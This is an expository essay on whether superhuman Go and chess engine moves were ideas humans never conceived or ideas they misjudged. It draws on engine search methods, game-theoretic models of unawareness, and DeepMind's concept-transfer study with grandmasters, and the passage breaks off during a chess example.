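# Were superhuman Go and chess moves unconceived by humans or misjudged by them?

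## How people and engines choose a move

Go and chess are two-player board games with no element of chance. Both players can see the whole board and every legal move. Computer programs called engines now play both games far better than people do. The engine Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the time, in 2016. Some of the engines' best moves looked like mistakes to the professionals watching. Either people had never thought of such moves, or they had known of them and wrongly rejected them. Telling which requires some vocabulary from both games and an account of how people and engines choose moves.

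### The two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty intersections, or points, of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones do not move once placed. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties, and connected stones of the same colour share their liberties. A player captures an opposing stone or connected group, removing all of it from the board, by occupying its last liberty. The British Go Association describes the aim as surrounding more territory than the opponent, where territory means the empty points that one side's stones enclose.

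Stones also affect points they do not enclose. A solid wall facing the open centre surrounds nothing yet, but it helps its owner in any nearby fight and may help enclose territory later. Players call this effect influence, and much of the opening is a trade between immediate territory and influence.

The edge of the board acts as a boundary that needs no stones. A corner therefore takes the fewest stones to enclose, a side takes more and the centre takes the most, which is why Nihon Kiin's *How to Play Go* recommends starting in the corners. Players must also decide how far from the edge to play. Pandanet's *Day Three*, a lesson for beginners, compares two players who have made the same number of moves, one along the second line from the edge and the other along the third and fourth. The player on the third and fourth lines has much more territory. But an opponent can slide underneath a stone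 on the fifth line, so players normally played on the third line for territory and on the fourth for influence. DeepMind, the AI laboratory that built AlphaGo, quotes a players' saying to the same effect, which ends "on the second line there is only defeat".

Chess players judge a position by its material (the total value of each side's remaining pieces), the safety of the kings, the space each side controls and the activity of the pieces (how freely they can move). These can conflict, as when a player sacrifices a piece to expose the enemy king. Older engines calculated a score from the same considerations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the engine Stockfish scored dozens of such features, multiplied each by a tuned weight and added them up. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that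 no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, and that engines had to learn from games how to judge positions.

### Candidates and judgement

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150, so the number of possible move sequences has about 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go. No person or machine can check them all.

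A human master chooses a move in two stages. First, a handful of moves, called candidate moves, come to mind as worth considering seriously. Black has 361 legal first moves in Go, but according to Go Magic's *Go Strategy and Tactics*, fewer than ten distinct opening moves account for 99.9% of all games. The master then judges each candidate by imagining the opponent's reply, the answer to that reply, and so on, until reaching a position clear enough to assess. Go players call this reading, and some of the strongest can read 40 moves ahead.

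The stages overlap in practice, since reading out one candidate often suggests another, but they can fail separately. A good move may never become a candidate, or the player may consider it and reject it because they misjudged where it led. A norm like the one about the third and fourth lines could keep a good move from coming to mind or make it look bad once it had. In both cases, the game record contains only the move the player made instead.

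### How AlphaGo does it

AlphaGo has a separate neural network for each of the two stages. A neural network is a program with a very large number of settings that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples.

The first part is the policy, which gives every legal move a probability before the program looks ahead. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the move that the human player had made. On positions it had not seen, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time. It is therefore a human-imitation policy, and the probability it gives a move estimates how likely a strong player is to play it. But it was trained only on the moves people played, not on those they considered and rejected. It should therefore give a very low probability both to moves that nobody thinks of and to moves that everybody considers and rejects.

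The second part produces a value estimate, the engine's estimate of the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind first tried training it on complete human games, but the network memorised who had won, because neighbouring positions in one game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by strengthening a copy of the policy through self-play (games of the engine against itself) and using it to generate 30 million new positions, each from a different game. AlphaGo also used rollouts, in which a fast, crude policy plays a position out to the end to see who wins, and it averaged the rollout result with the value estimate.

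AlphaGo uses tree search to combine the outputs of its networks. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The networks supply move probabilities and a value estimate for that position, and the search uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the path. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most often.

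What remains is how the search picks its path. At each position it examines next the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated so far after that move, from the point of view of the player making it. P is the policy's probability for the move. The search has already tried the move n times, out of N tries across all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

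The second term produces the candidates. For a move that the search has not tried, n is zero and the term is at its largest for a given P, so the search first tries moves with a high policy probability. Each further try raises n and shrinks the term, until Q, the judgement, determines the choice. Meanwhile √N grows slowly, so neglected moves can eventually be tried too.

The search can take a long time to try a move with a low P. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the settings for KataGo, an open-source Go engine that uses the same rule with c at 1.1. KataGo provisionally values an untried move at up to 0.2 below the position as a whole, so the bonus has to make up that difference before the search tries the move. If the leading move is worth about as much as the position as a whole, the search first tries a move with a P of 1% after a few hundred simulations. A move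 with a P of 0.1% takes more than 30,000, because the bonus grows only with the square root of N. Wu's test matches allowed 1,600 simulations per move, so the search would normally never examine the move with a P of 0.1%, however good it was.

A search can also reject a good move after trying it. KataGo mixes random noise into P during training to help it discover moves, and Wu noticed that a good move found this way could get a poor first evaluation, after which the search dropped it. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of simulations on every move that has received any, and this minimum grows with P and N. So an engine, much like a person, can pass over a good move because it gives the move too little attention or because it misjudges it. The parallel is loose, because an engine holds a number for every legal move and so is never unaware of one in the game theorists' sense of lacking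 the option entirely.

DeepMind's AlphaGo searched better with the policy trained to imitate human moves than with a copy strengthened by self-play, even though the copy won more than 80% of games between the two when neither searched ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues suspect this is because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while self-play concentrates the probabilities on a single best move. This is a guess about people based on the engine's results, as the study did not observe how human players think.

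### Engines that learned without human games

AlphaGo's successors kept the search rule and changed the training.

| Engine | Games | Human games in training | Networks | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Yes, followed by self-play | Separate policy and value networks | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | None | One network for both | No |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | None | One network for both | No |
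| KataGo | Go | None in the 2019 version; some outside data from 2020 | One network, which also predicts the score and who will own each point | No |

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero learned to play, starting from random moves. Search usually finds better moves than the network's policy does alone, so the team trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network then guided the next round of search, and the cycle repeated. After 4.9 million games in three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

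Search accounts for a large part of that strength. A later and larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the policy's first choice. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time.

The change in training also changed what P means. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than a day of training. A low P from AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence at best about what a person would play. Estimating how likely a person is to play a move requires a network trained for that purpose, such as the July 2024 network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which predicts the moves of players of different ranks and periods.

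AlphaZero applied the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, even though it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues call this selective search arguably more "human-like". Because it examines so few positions, it also relies more on the policy to start it with the right ones.

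KataGo reached a similar level in Go with about a fiftieth of the computation of a comparable engine, partly because its network also learns to predict the score and the ownership of each point, which gives it more to learn from than wins and losses alone. Its 2019 version used no outside games. According to its documentation, KataGo has made limited use of outside data since mid-2020, with mild benefits, but self-play remains its main method. The public training run that began in November 2020 has produced more than 106 million games, according to KataGo's training site.

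Researchers often use engines like these to judge human moves, but engines also err. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested the engine against a solver that plays certain positions perfectly, and KataGo succeeded 90.8% of the time. A Japanese collection from 1713 contains a Go problem that is often considered the hardest ever composed. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked on KataGo, reports that engines missed many of the key moves that human analysts had found in this problem. KataGo learned to handle it only after a week of training devoted mostly to it, and rediscovered one of the oddest human moves in the last few days of that week. It then proposed improvements on the human solution.

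### The question and the two readings

The most famous of the moves that surprised experts is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which professional commentators at first took for a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026). Human players could have gone wrong about moves like it either by failing to think of them or by misjudging them. The error may differ from one move to another, and between a single player and a whole tradition of play.

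On one reading, the moves were unconceived. An unconceived move or plan is one that never entered the set of options a player examined, so the player never judged it. The move was legal, but a master asked to list the candidates would have left it out. Judging the listed candidates more carefully would not have helped, because the move was not among them.

The other reading is that people misevaluated the moves. An individual player, or the players in a tradition, considered them or clearly knew of similar moves, and judged them wrongly. A master shown such a move would recognise it and could name its supposed flaw, for instance that the stone was too far from the edge or that the sacrifice gained too little. Listing more candidates would not have helped, because the move was already on the list or had been removed for a bad reason.

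## What "unconceived" can mean when every legal move is visible

No legal move in Go or chess is literally unconceived, because the rules are public and the whole board is visible. Any competent player could point to every legal move, even in a Go position with 250 of them, within a few minutes. For "unconceived" to describe anything real, the player's thinking must have lacked something other than the legal move.

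### The move, the plan and the concept

In the simplest sense, a move is unconceived when the player never considers it as a candidate, even though they could point to it if asked.

A player can examine a move without conceiving of the plan it could begin. Suppose a chess player considers advancing a pawn on the edge of the board, sees that it gains a little space, and decides that other moves gain more. The same advance might have begun a six-move plan to open a line of attack against the enemy king. If that plan never occurred to the player, it was unconceived, even though the player considered and judged its first move.

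A player can also lack a concept, meaning a general idea for describing positions that makes a family of plans worth trying. For example, a Go player who has never learned about influence sees a stone on the fourth line only as a weaker claim to territory than a stone on the third. Such a player can study the fourth-line move for ten minutes and still reject it, because more careful counting won't help someone who counts only territory.

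The same mistake can therefore get a different label at each level. The Go player who knew nothing of influence considered the fourth-line move but misevaluated it. The plans that would have used the influence never occurred to the player, so they were unconceived. When someone remarks that people "had never thought of" an engine's move, they could mean any of the three levels, and evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, an old game record with the same stone on the same point shows that somebody thought of the move, but not whether that player had the plan.

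### Unawareness in game theory

Game theorists and economists have a stricter notion, which they developed for people who lack an option or event from their picture of a situation. Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, distinguish three states of mind about a statement such as "it rains". A person may be certain whether it is true. A person may be uncertain and know that they are uncertain. Or they may not know, not know that they do not know, and so on without end, because the matter is not in their mind at all. Only this last state is unawareness. Writing K for "the person knows that", the definition of awareness is

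aware of p = Kp, or (not Kp, and K(not Kp))

Modica and Rustichini add an axiom of symmetry, under which a person who is aware of a statement is also aware of its negation, and vice versa. They also distinguish unawareness from weak reasoning, since someone who has few things in mind may still reason perfectly about them. A chess player could likewise calculate every candidate move without error and lose because the winning move was not among them.

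In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2020) models unawareness as a collection of ordinary games: the game as each player sees it, the game as each player thinks the others see it, and so on. One player's version may leave out some of the other's moves. Feinberg allows that a version may be restricted because the player is unaware of something or because they kept only the aspects they thought most important. A chess player's short list of candidate moves could arise in either way.

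In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo (2007) give an example of a game in which two players move in turn. Player A can end the game at once, which gives each player a payoff of 1. If A continues, player B chooses between a move that gives A 2 and B 3, and a move that gives A 0 and B 2. If A knows about both of B's moves, A can continue and expect 2, because B prefers 3 to 2. But if A is unaware of the move B prefers, continuing seems to lead to 0, so A ends the game and takes 1.

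In this example A considered continuing but misjudged it, because A had left out a later move. A chess player can likewise examine a sacrifice and reject it because a quiet follow-up, five moves later, never came to mind. The player misevaluated the sacrifice because they had not conceived of the follow-up. So a claim about which error people made needs to specify the move in the sequence as well as the level.

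An option that a player is unaware of is also different from one that the player does not have. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) shows the difference with two people choosing a concert. Suppose the second person would most like to hear Mozart in a distant town, and needs the first person's car to get there. If the first keeps the car, the second notices and can work out what the first intends to do. Suppose instead that the Mozart concert is in town, but the second person has never heard of it. If the first doesn't mention it, the second learns nothing from the silence, because the second doesn't know that anything was left out.

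### Unawareness and probability zero

Being unaware of something may seem to amount to giving it probability zero, because in both cases a person plans as though it will not happen. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2012) quotes a referee who called this view "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature.

Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, uses betting to distinguish being unaware of an event from giving it probability zero. Someone who gives an event probability zero would always want to bet against it, whereas someone unaware of the event can bet neither on it nor against it. Probabilities cannot represent this inability to bet either way, because an event and its opposite cannot both have probability zero.

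Schipper turns the point into a test of choices. A buyer is considering a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and there are three contracts that differ only in one clause:

- Under contract 1, the buyer is responsible for the lawsuit.
- Under contract 2, the seller is responsible.
- Under contract 3, the seller is responsible, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens.

A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but dislikes contract 3, which would mean a guaranteed extra payment. A buyer who is sure of the lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 but dislikes 1. A buyer who missed the clause and has never thought about a lawsuit is indifferent among all three. In general, a person is unaware of an event if their choices ignore both what happens when it occurs and what happens when it doesn't.

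In chess, the event could be that a certain sacrifice is the best move. A player who examined the sacrifice and confidently rejected it would offer long odds against it, while a player who never thought of it would have no view to bet on. But offering the bet draws the player's attention to the sacrifice. Li notes the same problem with the general test, because asking people to rank bets on an event makes them aware of it.

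Heifetz and colleagues describe a case where the difference can be seen without asking directly. A decision-maker must choose between two policies, each right for one state of the world. An expert who can see the state recommends one. Both lose 1 if the chosen policy does not fit the state, and the expert loses a further 10 for a false recommendation. The decision-maker expects the first state, but the expert recommends the policy for the second.

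A decision-maker who knew of the second state but gave it probability zero follows the surprising advice, because it makes sense only if that state has occurred. A decision-maker who was unaware of the second state ignores the advice, because it looks like a pointless lie that leaves the expert worse off. Heifetz and colleagues add that the surprised decision-maker may invent a wrong explanation, such as that the expert's interests are now opposed to their own, and ignore the advice for that reason.

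When a strong player makes a baffling move, a spectator who has no idea what it could be for will tend to call it a blunder. A spectator who knew the idea but had dismissed it can conclude that it must work after all, but only if they trust the player. If they doubt the player and had firm reasons for thinking the move bad, they will call it a blunder too. A spectator's first reaction is therefore poor evidence of whether they had never thought of the idea or had misjudged it.

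### What carries over to Go and chess

The main idea that carries over is the difference between having a low opinion of an option and having no opinion of it. The picture of a player who reasons well within too small a version of the game also carries over.

Go and chess players can see every legal move, so they cannot be literally unaware of one, but whether they can be unaware of a plan is a harder question. Many formal models of awareness assume that a person who is aware of all the parts of a statement is aware of the whole. Every plan in Go is a sequence of legal moves, so on this assumption a player who is aware of every move is aware of every plan. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, concedes that the assumption is "not completely innocent", because people sometimes fail to connect their thoughts. In Go and chess, failing to connect moves into a plan is most of what "unconceived" could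 mean, so these models leave out the case in dispute.

Missing concepts fit the theory better. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper model awareness as a set of vocabularies, some richer than others, in which a poorer vocabulary can't express some facts that a richer one can. A player who lacks the concept of influence sees the same stones as a professional but describes them in a poorer vocabulary.

A failure to compute can also look like unawareness. The rules of Go and chess determine the result of any move if both sides play perfectly afterward, but players do not know that result because the calculation is too long. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, point out more generally that a person may be able to assign a probability to every state and a value to every outcome, and still find it hard to compute what an act leads to.

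Part of the theory of awareness fails to distinguish these lapses. The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced a logic in which people implicitly know everything that follows from what they know, and explicitly know whatever part of it they are also aware of. This gives an absurd result in chess. The rules determine whether a sacrifice wins, so a player would know that it wins as soon as the thought "this sacrifice wins" came to mind, without any calculation. Kubono and Tojo (2025) raise a related objection to the definition in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*. They argue that inferences inside a person's implicit knowledge can produce conclusions that nobody would count as explicit knowledge.

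Halpern and Rêgo suggest fitting the theory to chess by reading "unaware" as "unable to compute", since players understand every move in principle but not every consequence. This may give a more realistic model of chess, but it is the wrong choice for separating unconceived moves from misevaluated ones. A player who studied a sacrifice for half an hour and misjudged its consequences would count as unaware, even though they had considered the move and misevaluated it.

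### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A third position rejects the choice between the two readings and treats an unconceived move as a misevaluated one on which the player spent almost no time. Nobody can examine 250 moves carefully, so a player leaves most of them out. On this view, leaving a move out is a quick judgement that it is bad.

The search rule that AlphaGo and its successors use shows how this could work. The search next examines the move with the highest Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Suppose that c is 2, and that the favourite move has a value of 0.50 and a prior of 0.70. The search has not yet tried another move, which it provisionally assumes to be worth 0.45. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that every simulation goes to the favourite until the other move overtakes it. After N simulations the scores are

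favourite: 0.50 + 1.4 × √N / (1 + N)

untried move: 0.45 + 2 × P × √N

If the untried move has a prior of 0.25, its score is still slightly lower after two simulations, at 1.157 against 1.160. After three, its score is higher, at 1.32 against 1.11, and the search examines it. If its prior is 0.0001, its bonus grows so slowly that its score catches up only after about 76,000 simulations, when both scores are close to 0.505.

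| Prior of the untried move | Simulations before the first look, if assumed worth 0.45 | The same, if assumed worth 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 94 | 70 |
| 0.001 | about 1,700 | about 700 |
| 0.0001 | about 76,000 | about 7,000 |

The same formula produces every row, and the rows differ only in how many simulations the engine runs before it examines the move. With the assumed value of 0.45, an engine that stops at 1,600 simulations examines only the moves in the top two rows, while the same engine with 100,000 simulations examines all four. Whether the engine leaves a move out therefore depends partly on how long it searches. It also depends on the assumed value, which is a guess. At the lowest prior, raising that value from 0.45 to 0.50 cuts the number of simulations needed by a factor of about eleven.

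Devanur and Fortnow (2009), in *A Computational Theory of Awareness and Decision Making*, define unawareness similarly. They measure how unaware someone is of an object by how long the person takes to generate it, given a context and the available sources of information, including memory. Asked to name US presidents, most people produce George Washington quickly and James Garfield slowly, if at all. By this measure, the table shows how unaware the engine is of each move. Schipper, in *Awareness*, instead calls awareness "essentially dichotomous", meaning that a person either has a thing in mind or does not.

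Li gives another argument for the third position. Alex faces an urn of red, black and white balls and is unaware that any are red. He will presumably bet that the ball is black or white, just as he would if he had given red a probability of zero. A player who chooses the best of five candidates likewise acts as though the other 245 legal moves were worse. Li uses the term "partial unawareness" for cases like Alex's, where a person unknowingly makes an assumption about the missing possibility. *Now that you mention it* (Franke and de Jager, 2008) also builds such assumptions into its model of how people become aware of something. Never considering a move can therefore have the same effect as misjudging it.

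But a move can be slow to come to mind without the player having a low opinion of it. Devanur and Fortnow separate the process that generates options from the measure of how good they are. In one of their examples, a research paper sinks towards the middle of a stack as its owner adds others on top. The owner becomes less aware of the paper without thinking any worse of it. The third position therefore requires both that attention comes in degrees and that the order in which moves come to mind depends on how good they seem.

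AlphaGo's policy gives low probabilities both to moves that players rejected and to moves they never thought of, so a low probability doesn't show which happened. In AlphaGo Zero's policy, a low probability may mean that earlier searches rated the move poorly or that they barely explored it.

The two errors also need different repairs. Suppose that the untried move in the example is really worth 0.60, and that the value network would estimate this correctly as soon as the search reached the resulting position. With a prior of 0.25, the engine finds the move almost at once. With a prior of 0.0001 and 1,600 simulations, it never does, and improving the value network's estimate of that position would make no difference because the search never reaches it. If instead the prior is 0.25 and the network wrongly values the position at 0.40, the engine tries the move early and then neglects it. Raising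 the prior would mostly make the engine spend more simulations on a position it misjudges. It needs a better estimate, or a search deep enough to correct the one it has.

The third position is right that the line between unconceived and misjudged moves can blur, and the engine's formula shows no sharp break between them. The distinction still matters because the two errors need different corrections. It is also unclear whether people resemble the engine here, since an engine assigns a number to every legal move and a person may assign none to most of them.

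### Signs that would tell the readings apart

The most direct evidence is whether the player mentioned the move while thinking aloud, in commentary or in notes on the game. A player who names a move and gives a reason against it has considered it. Silence is weaker evidence, because people do not report every move they glance at, and a rejection that takes half a second may leave nothing to report. A mention alone also does not show that the player saw the plan behind the move.

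Showing the player the move can also help distinguish an unconceived move from a misjudged one. If the player sees at once that it is good, their judgement was sound and the move had not come to mind. If they think it is bad until they see a long analysis, they had probably been misjudging moves of that kind. However, they may also reject a move because they haven't seen the follow-up. It would therefore help to reveal the move first, then the follow-up, then the explanation, and to note when their verdict changes. The player should also not know that an engine chose the move, or they may defer to it. A fair test would mix good and bad moves without labelling them.

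How far the change of mind spreads also matters. Li argues that becoming aware of a new possibility can reverse a person's preferences among options they already knew, because it reveals connections they had missed. If so, a player who learns a new plan may re-rank several old candidate moves, including some in other positions. But correcting a mistaken rule of thumb, such as the norm about the third and fourth lines, could have equally wide effects, so a widespread change is at best suggestive evidence that the player hadn't conceived of the plan.

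Old games and books can show whether earlier players tried the move and dropped it. If they did, and wrote down why, then they considered the move and judged it, rightly or wrongly. The evidence is weaker if they used the move for a different purpose, or if it went out of fashion without anyone refuting it. The record also doesn't show what later players had in mind. If one generation tries a move and rejects it by mistake, its teachers may stop showing it to their pupils, who then never consider it. The move is unconceived for those pupils, even though earlier players in the same tradition considered and misjudged it.

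## The case that engines hold ideas humans did not have

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford have made the most detailed case that engines hold ideas people lack. They searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts missing from human games, then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported the work in a preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and later in a journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

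### What only machines know

Schut and colleagues picture two overlapping circles. H contains human concepts and knowledge and the abilities that come with them, and M contains the machine equivalents. The part of M outside H, written M − H, contains what is unique to machines. Schut and colleagues' favourite example from this region is AlphaGo's move 37.

Been Kim, one of the researchers, compares the gap between the circles to the gap between two cultures. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, a feeling between liking and love that grows slowly and is never romantic. To explain it fully, Kim would have to teach the listener a good deal about Korean culture. If an engine's idea is foreign in this way, a player who misses it lacks the concept.

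But M − H covers more than missing concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set computing power aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". Suppose every master knows that active pieces can make up for a lost pawn, but masters consistently underrate how much. An engine that rates this correctly is reasoning in a new way with an old idea, so its advantage belongs to M − H even though the masters only misjudged something they already knew about. Showing that M − H exists therefore does not show that people had never conceived of the engine's moves.

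Chess is a convenient place to look for such knowledge. Kim points out that in most fields it is hard to show that a machine is better than people, to identify the best human expert, or to check that the expert has learned something new. In chess, ratings show how strong machines and people are, and puzzles can test whether an expert has learned something. AlphaZero also learned without human games, so its concepts may differ from human ones, although *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many of them are human concepts.

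### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The team looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23, where each list has 16,384 entries. They represent a concept as a vector, a list of weights with one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position. This method assumes that the network stores concepts in this additive form. Many studies of neural networks support that assumption, but the method would miss any concept stored in another way.

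To find the vector for a known concept, such as control of an open file, a researcher can collect positions that have it and positions that lack it. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so the team used AlphaZero's tree search instead. From a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. If AlphaZero prefers a line for some reason, then whatever it is aiming at should be more strongly present along that line. The team therefore looked for a vector such that, after every move t,

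concept score in the chosen line ≥ concept score in the rejected line

If a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The team also added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one a move or more later, and ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary. Among the vectors that meet all the conditions, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size. This makes most of the weights zero, leaving only those needed to meet the conditions.

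The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The team wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, so they compared two versions, one rated 75 Elo points above the other, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. Both versions were already superhuman, according to Kim.

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar concepts or fitted only a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. They first collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison,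 they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The students that studied prototypes improved more than the comparison students. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit was a general improvement in play. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The result shows that the surviving vectors pick out positions with something useful in common, but not that the concepts are new to humans, because a weak network can also learn much that every chess master already knows.

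### Measuring what is new

Two further calculations are meant to show that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games do not. In the first, Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. They then computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and used it as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

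| Positions from | Rank of the input | Rank at layer 19 | Rank at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games vary in 412 more directions than the human games, a difference of about 5%. By the same measure, the input column shows that AlphaZero's positions are themselves slightly less varied than the human ones, so more varied positions do not explain the difference.

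The activations come from a network that trained on AlphaZero's games, and a network is likely to represent the kinds of position it trained on in finer detail. That could give AlphaZero's games the higher rank even if grandmasters fully understood those positions. A direction in the activations is also not the same thing as an idea about chess.

The second calculation gives each concept a novelty score. The team extracted a set of basic directions from the human games and another from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild the concept's vector as a weighted sum of k directions from one set or the other. In words, the score is

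novelty = error when rebuilding from human games − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's games

A positive score means AlphaZero's games supply better building blocks for the concept. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

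The novelty score compares AlphaZero's internal representations of two sets of positions and does not measure what humans thought. Like AlphaGo's policy, it is based on the moves people played, not those they considered and rejected, so it cannot distinguish unconceived moves from misjudged ones. The score may also be biased toward rating the vectors as novel, because the team found them in positions from AlphaZero's games and then tested whether AlphaZero's games or human games reconstructed them better.

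A network that imitates people would make a useful comparison. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies similar methods to such networks, in the hope of learning what information people rely on when they choose a move. Such a network could represent an idea that players weigh and usually reject, if the idea helped to predict what they play instead. The novelty score cannot detect that representation.

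In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, and they describe these layers as drifting towards "alien" representations. This seems to favour the DeepMind and Oxford team's view, but it does not show that new concepts have replaced the human ones. The deeper layers are closer to the choice of move, so the network may use the concept of central control early on and then keep only what it implies about which move to play.

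Outsiders cannot repeat the original analysis because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the idea of contrasting better and worse lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and provides the code for its analysis.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then tested four grandmasters. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues do not say who got which score.

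The study had three phases. Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common. The team assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and gave each player different concepts.

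| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

For the fourth player, the preprint gives a final score of 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. The journal version gives 7 out of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits only the preprint's score. The team counted 36 to 48 puzzles per player, including the second showing of the first set, so each player saw 24 to 31 different puzzles.

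Together the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error is too small to fit their other figures. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Whole-puzzle changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore at most about three standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures, so it is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

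The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much the players would have gained from seeing AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They may have learned only that the answer was usually a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. Even so, grandmaster 1 went from none to five, and a hint to look for something odd could account for some of that. The test on student networks included a comparison with random positions, and a similar comparison would have been just as useful with people.

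A puzzle counted as solved when the player found AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good guide, but a player who learned to predict AlphaZero's choices would gain points even where another move was just as good. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero aims for the best possible play, whereas a person may choose a move to trouble a human opponent.

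Kim finds the gains remarkable because coaches can spend weeks or even years teaching players of this level one new thing. But the speed could count against the claim that the concepts were wholly new. The players had four examples per concept and no explanation, and an idea that someone can pick up from so little is probably close to ideas they already have. A truly foreign concept would probably have produced no improvement in this study. Kim says there were some concepts that none of the players learned. Those are the best candidates for ideas that people lack, although the puzzles may have been too hard.

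### A queen for two minor pieces

One of the puzzles illustrates these concepts. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, moving a bishop to e3, which brings a new piece into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero prefers 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal.

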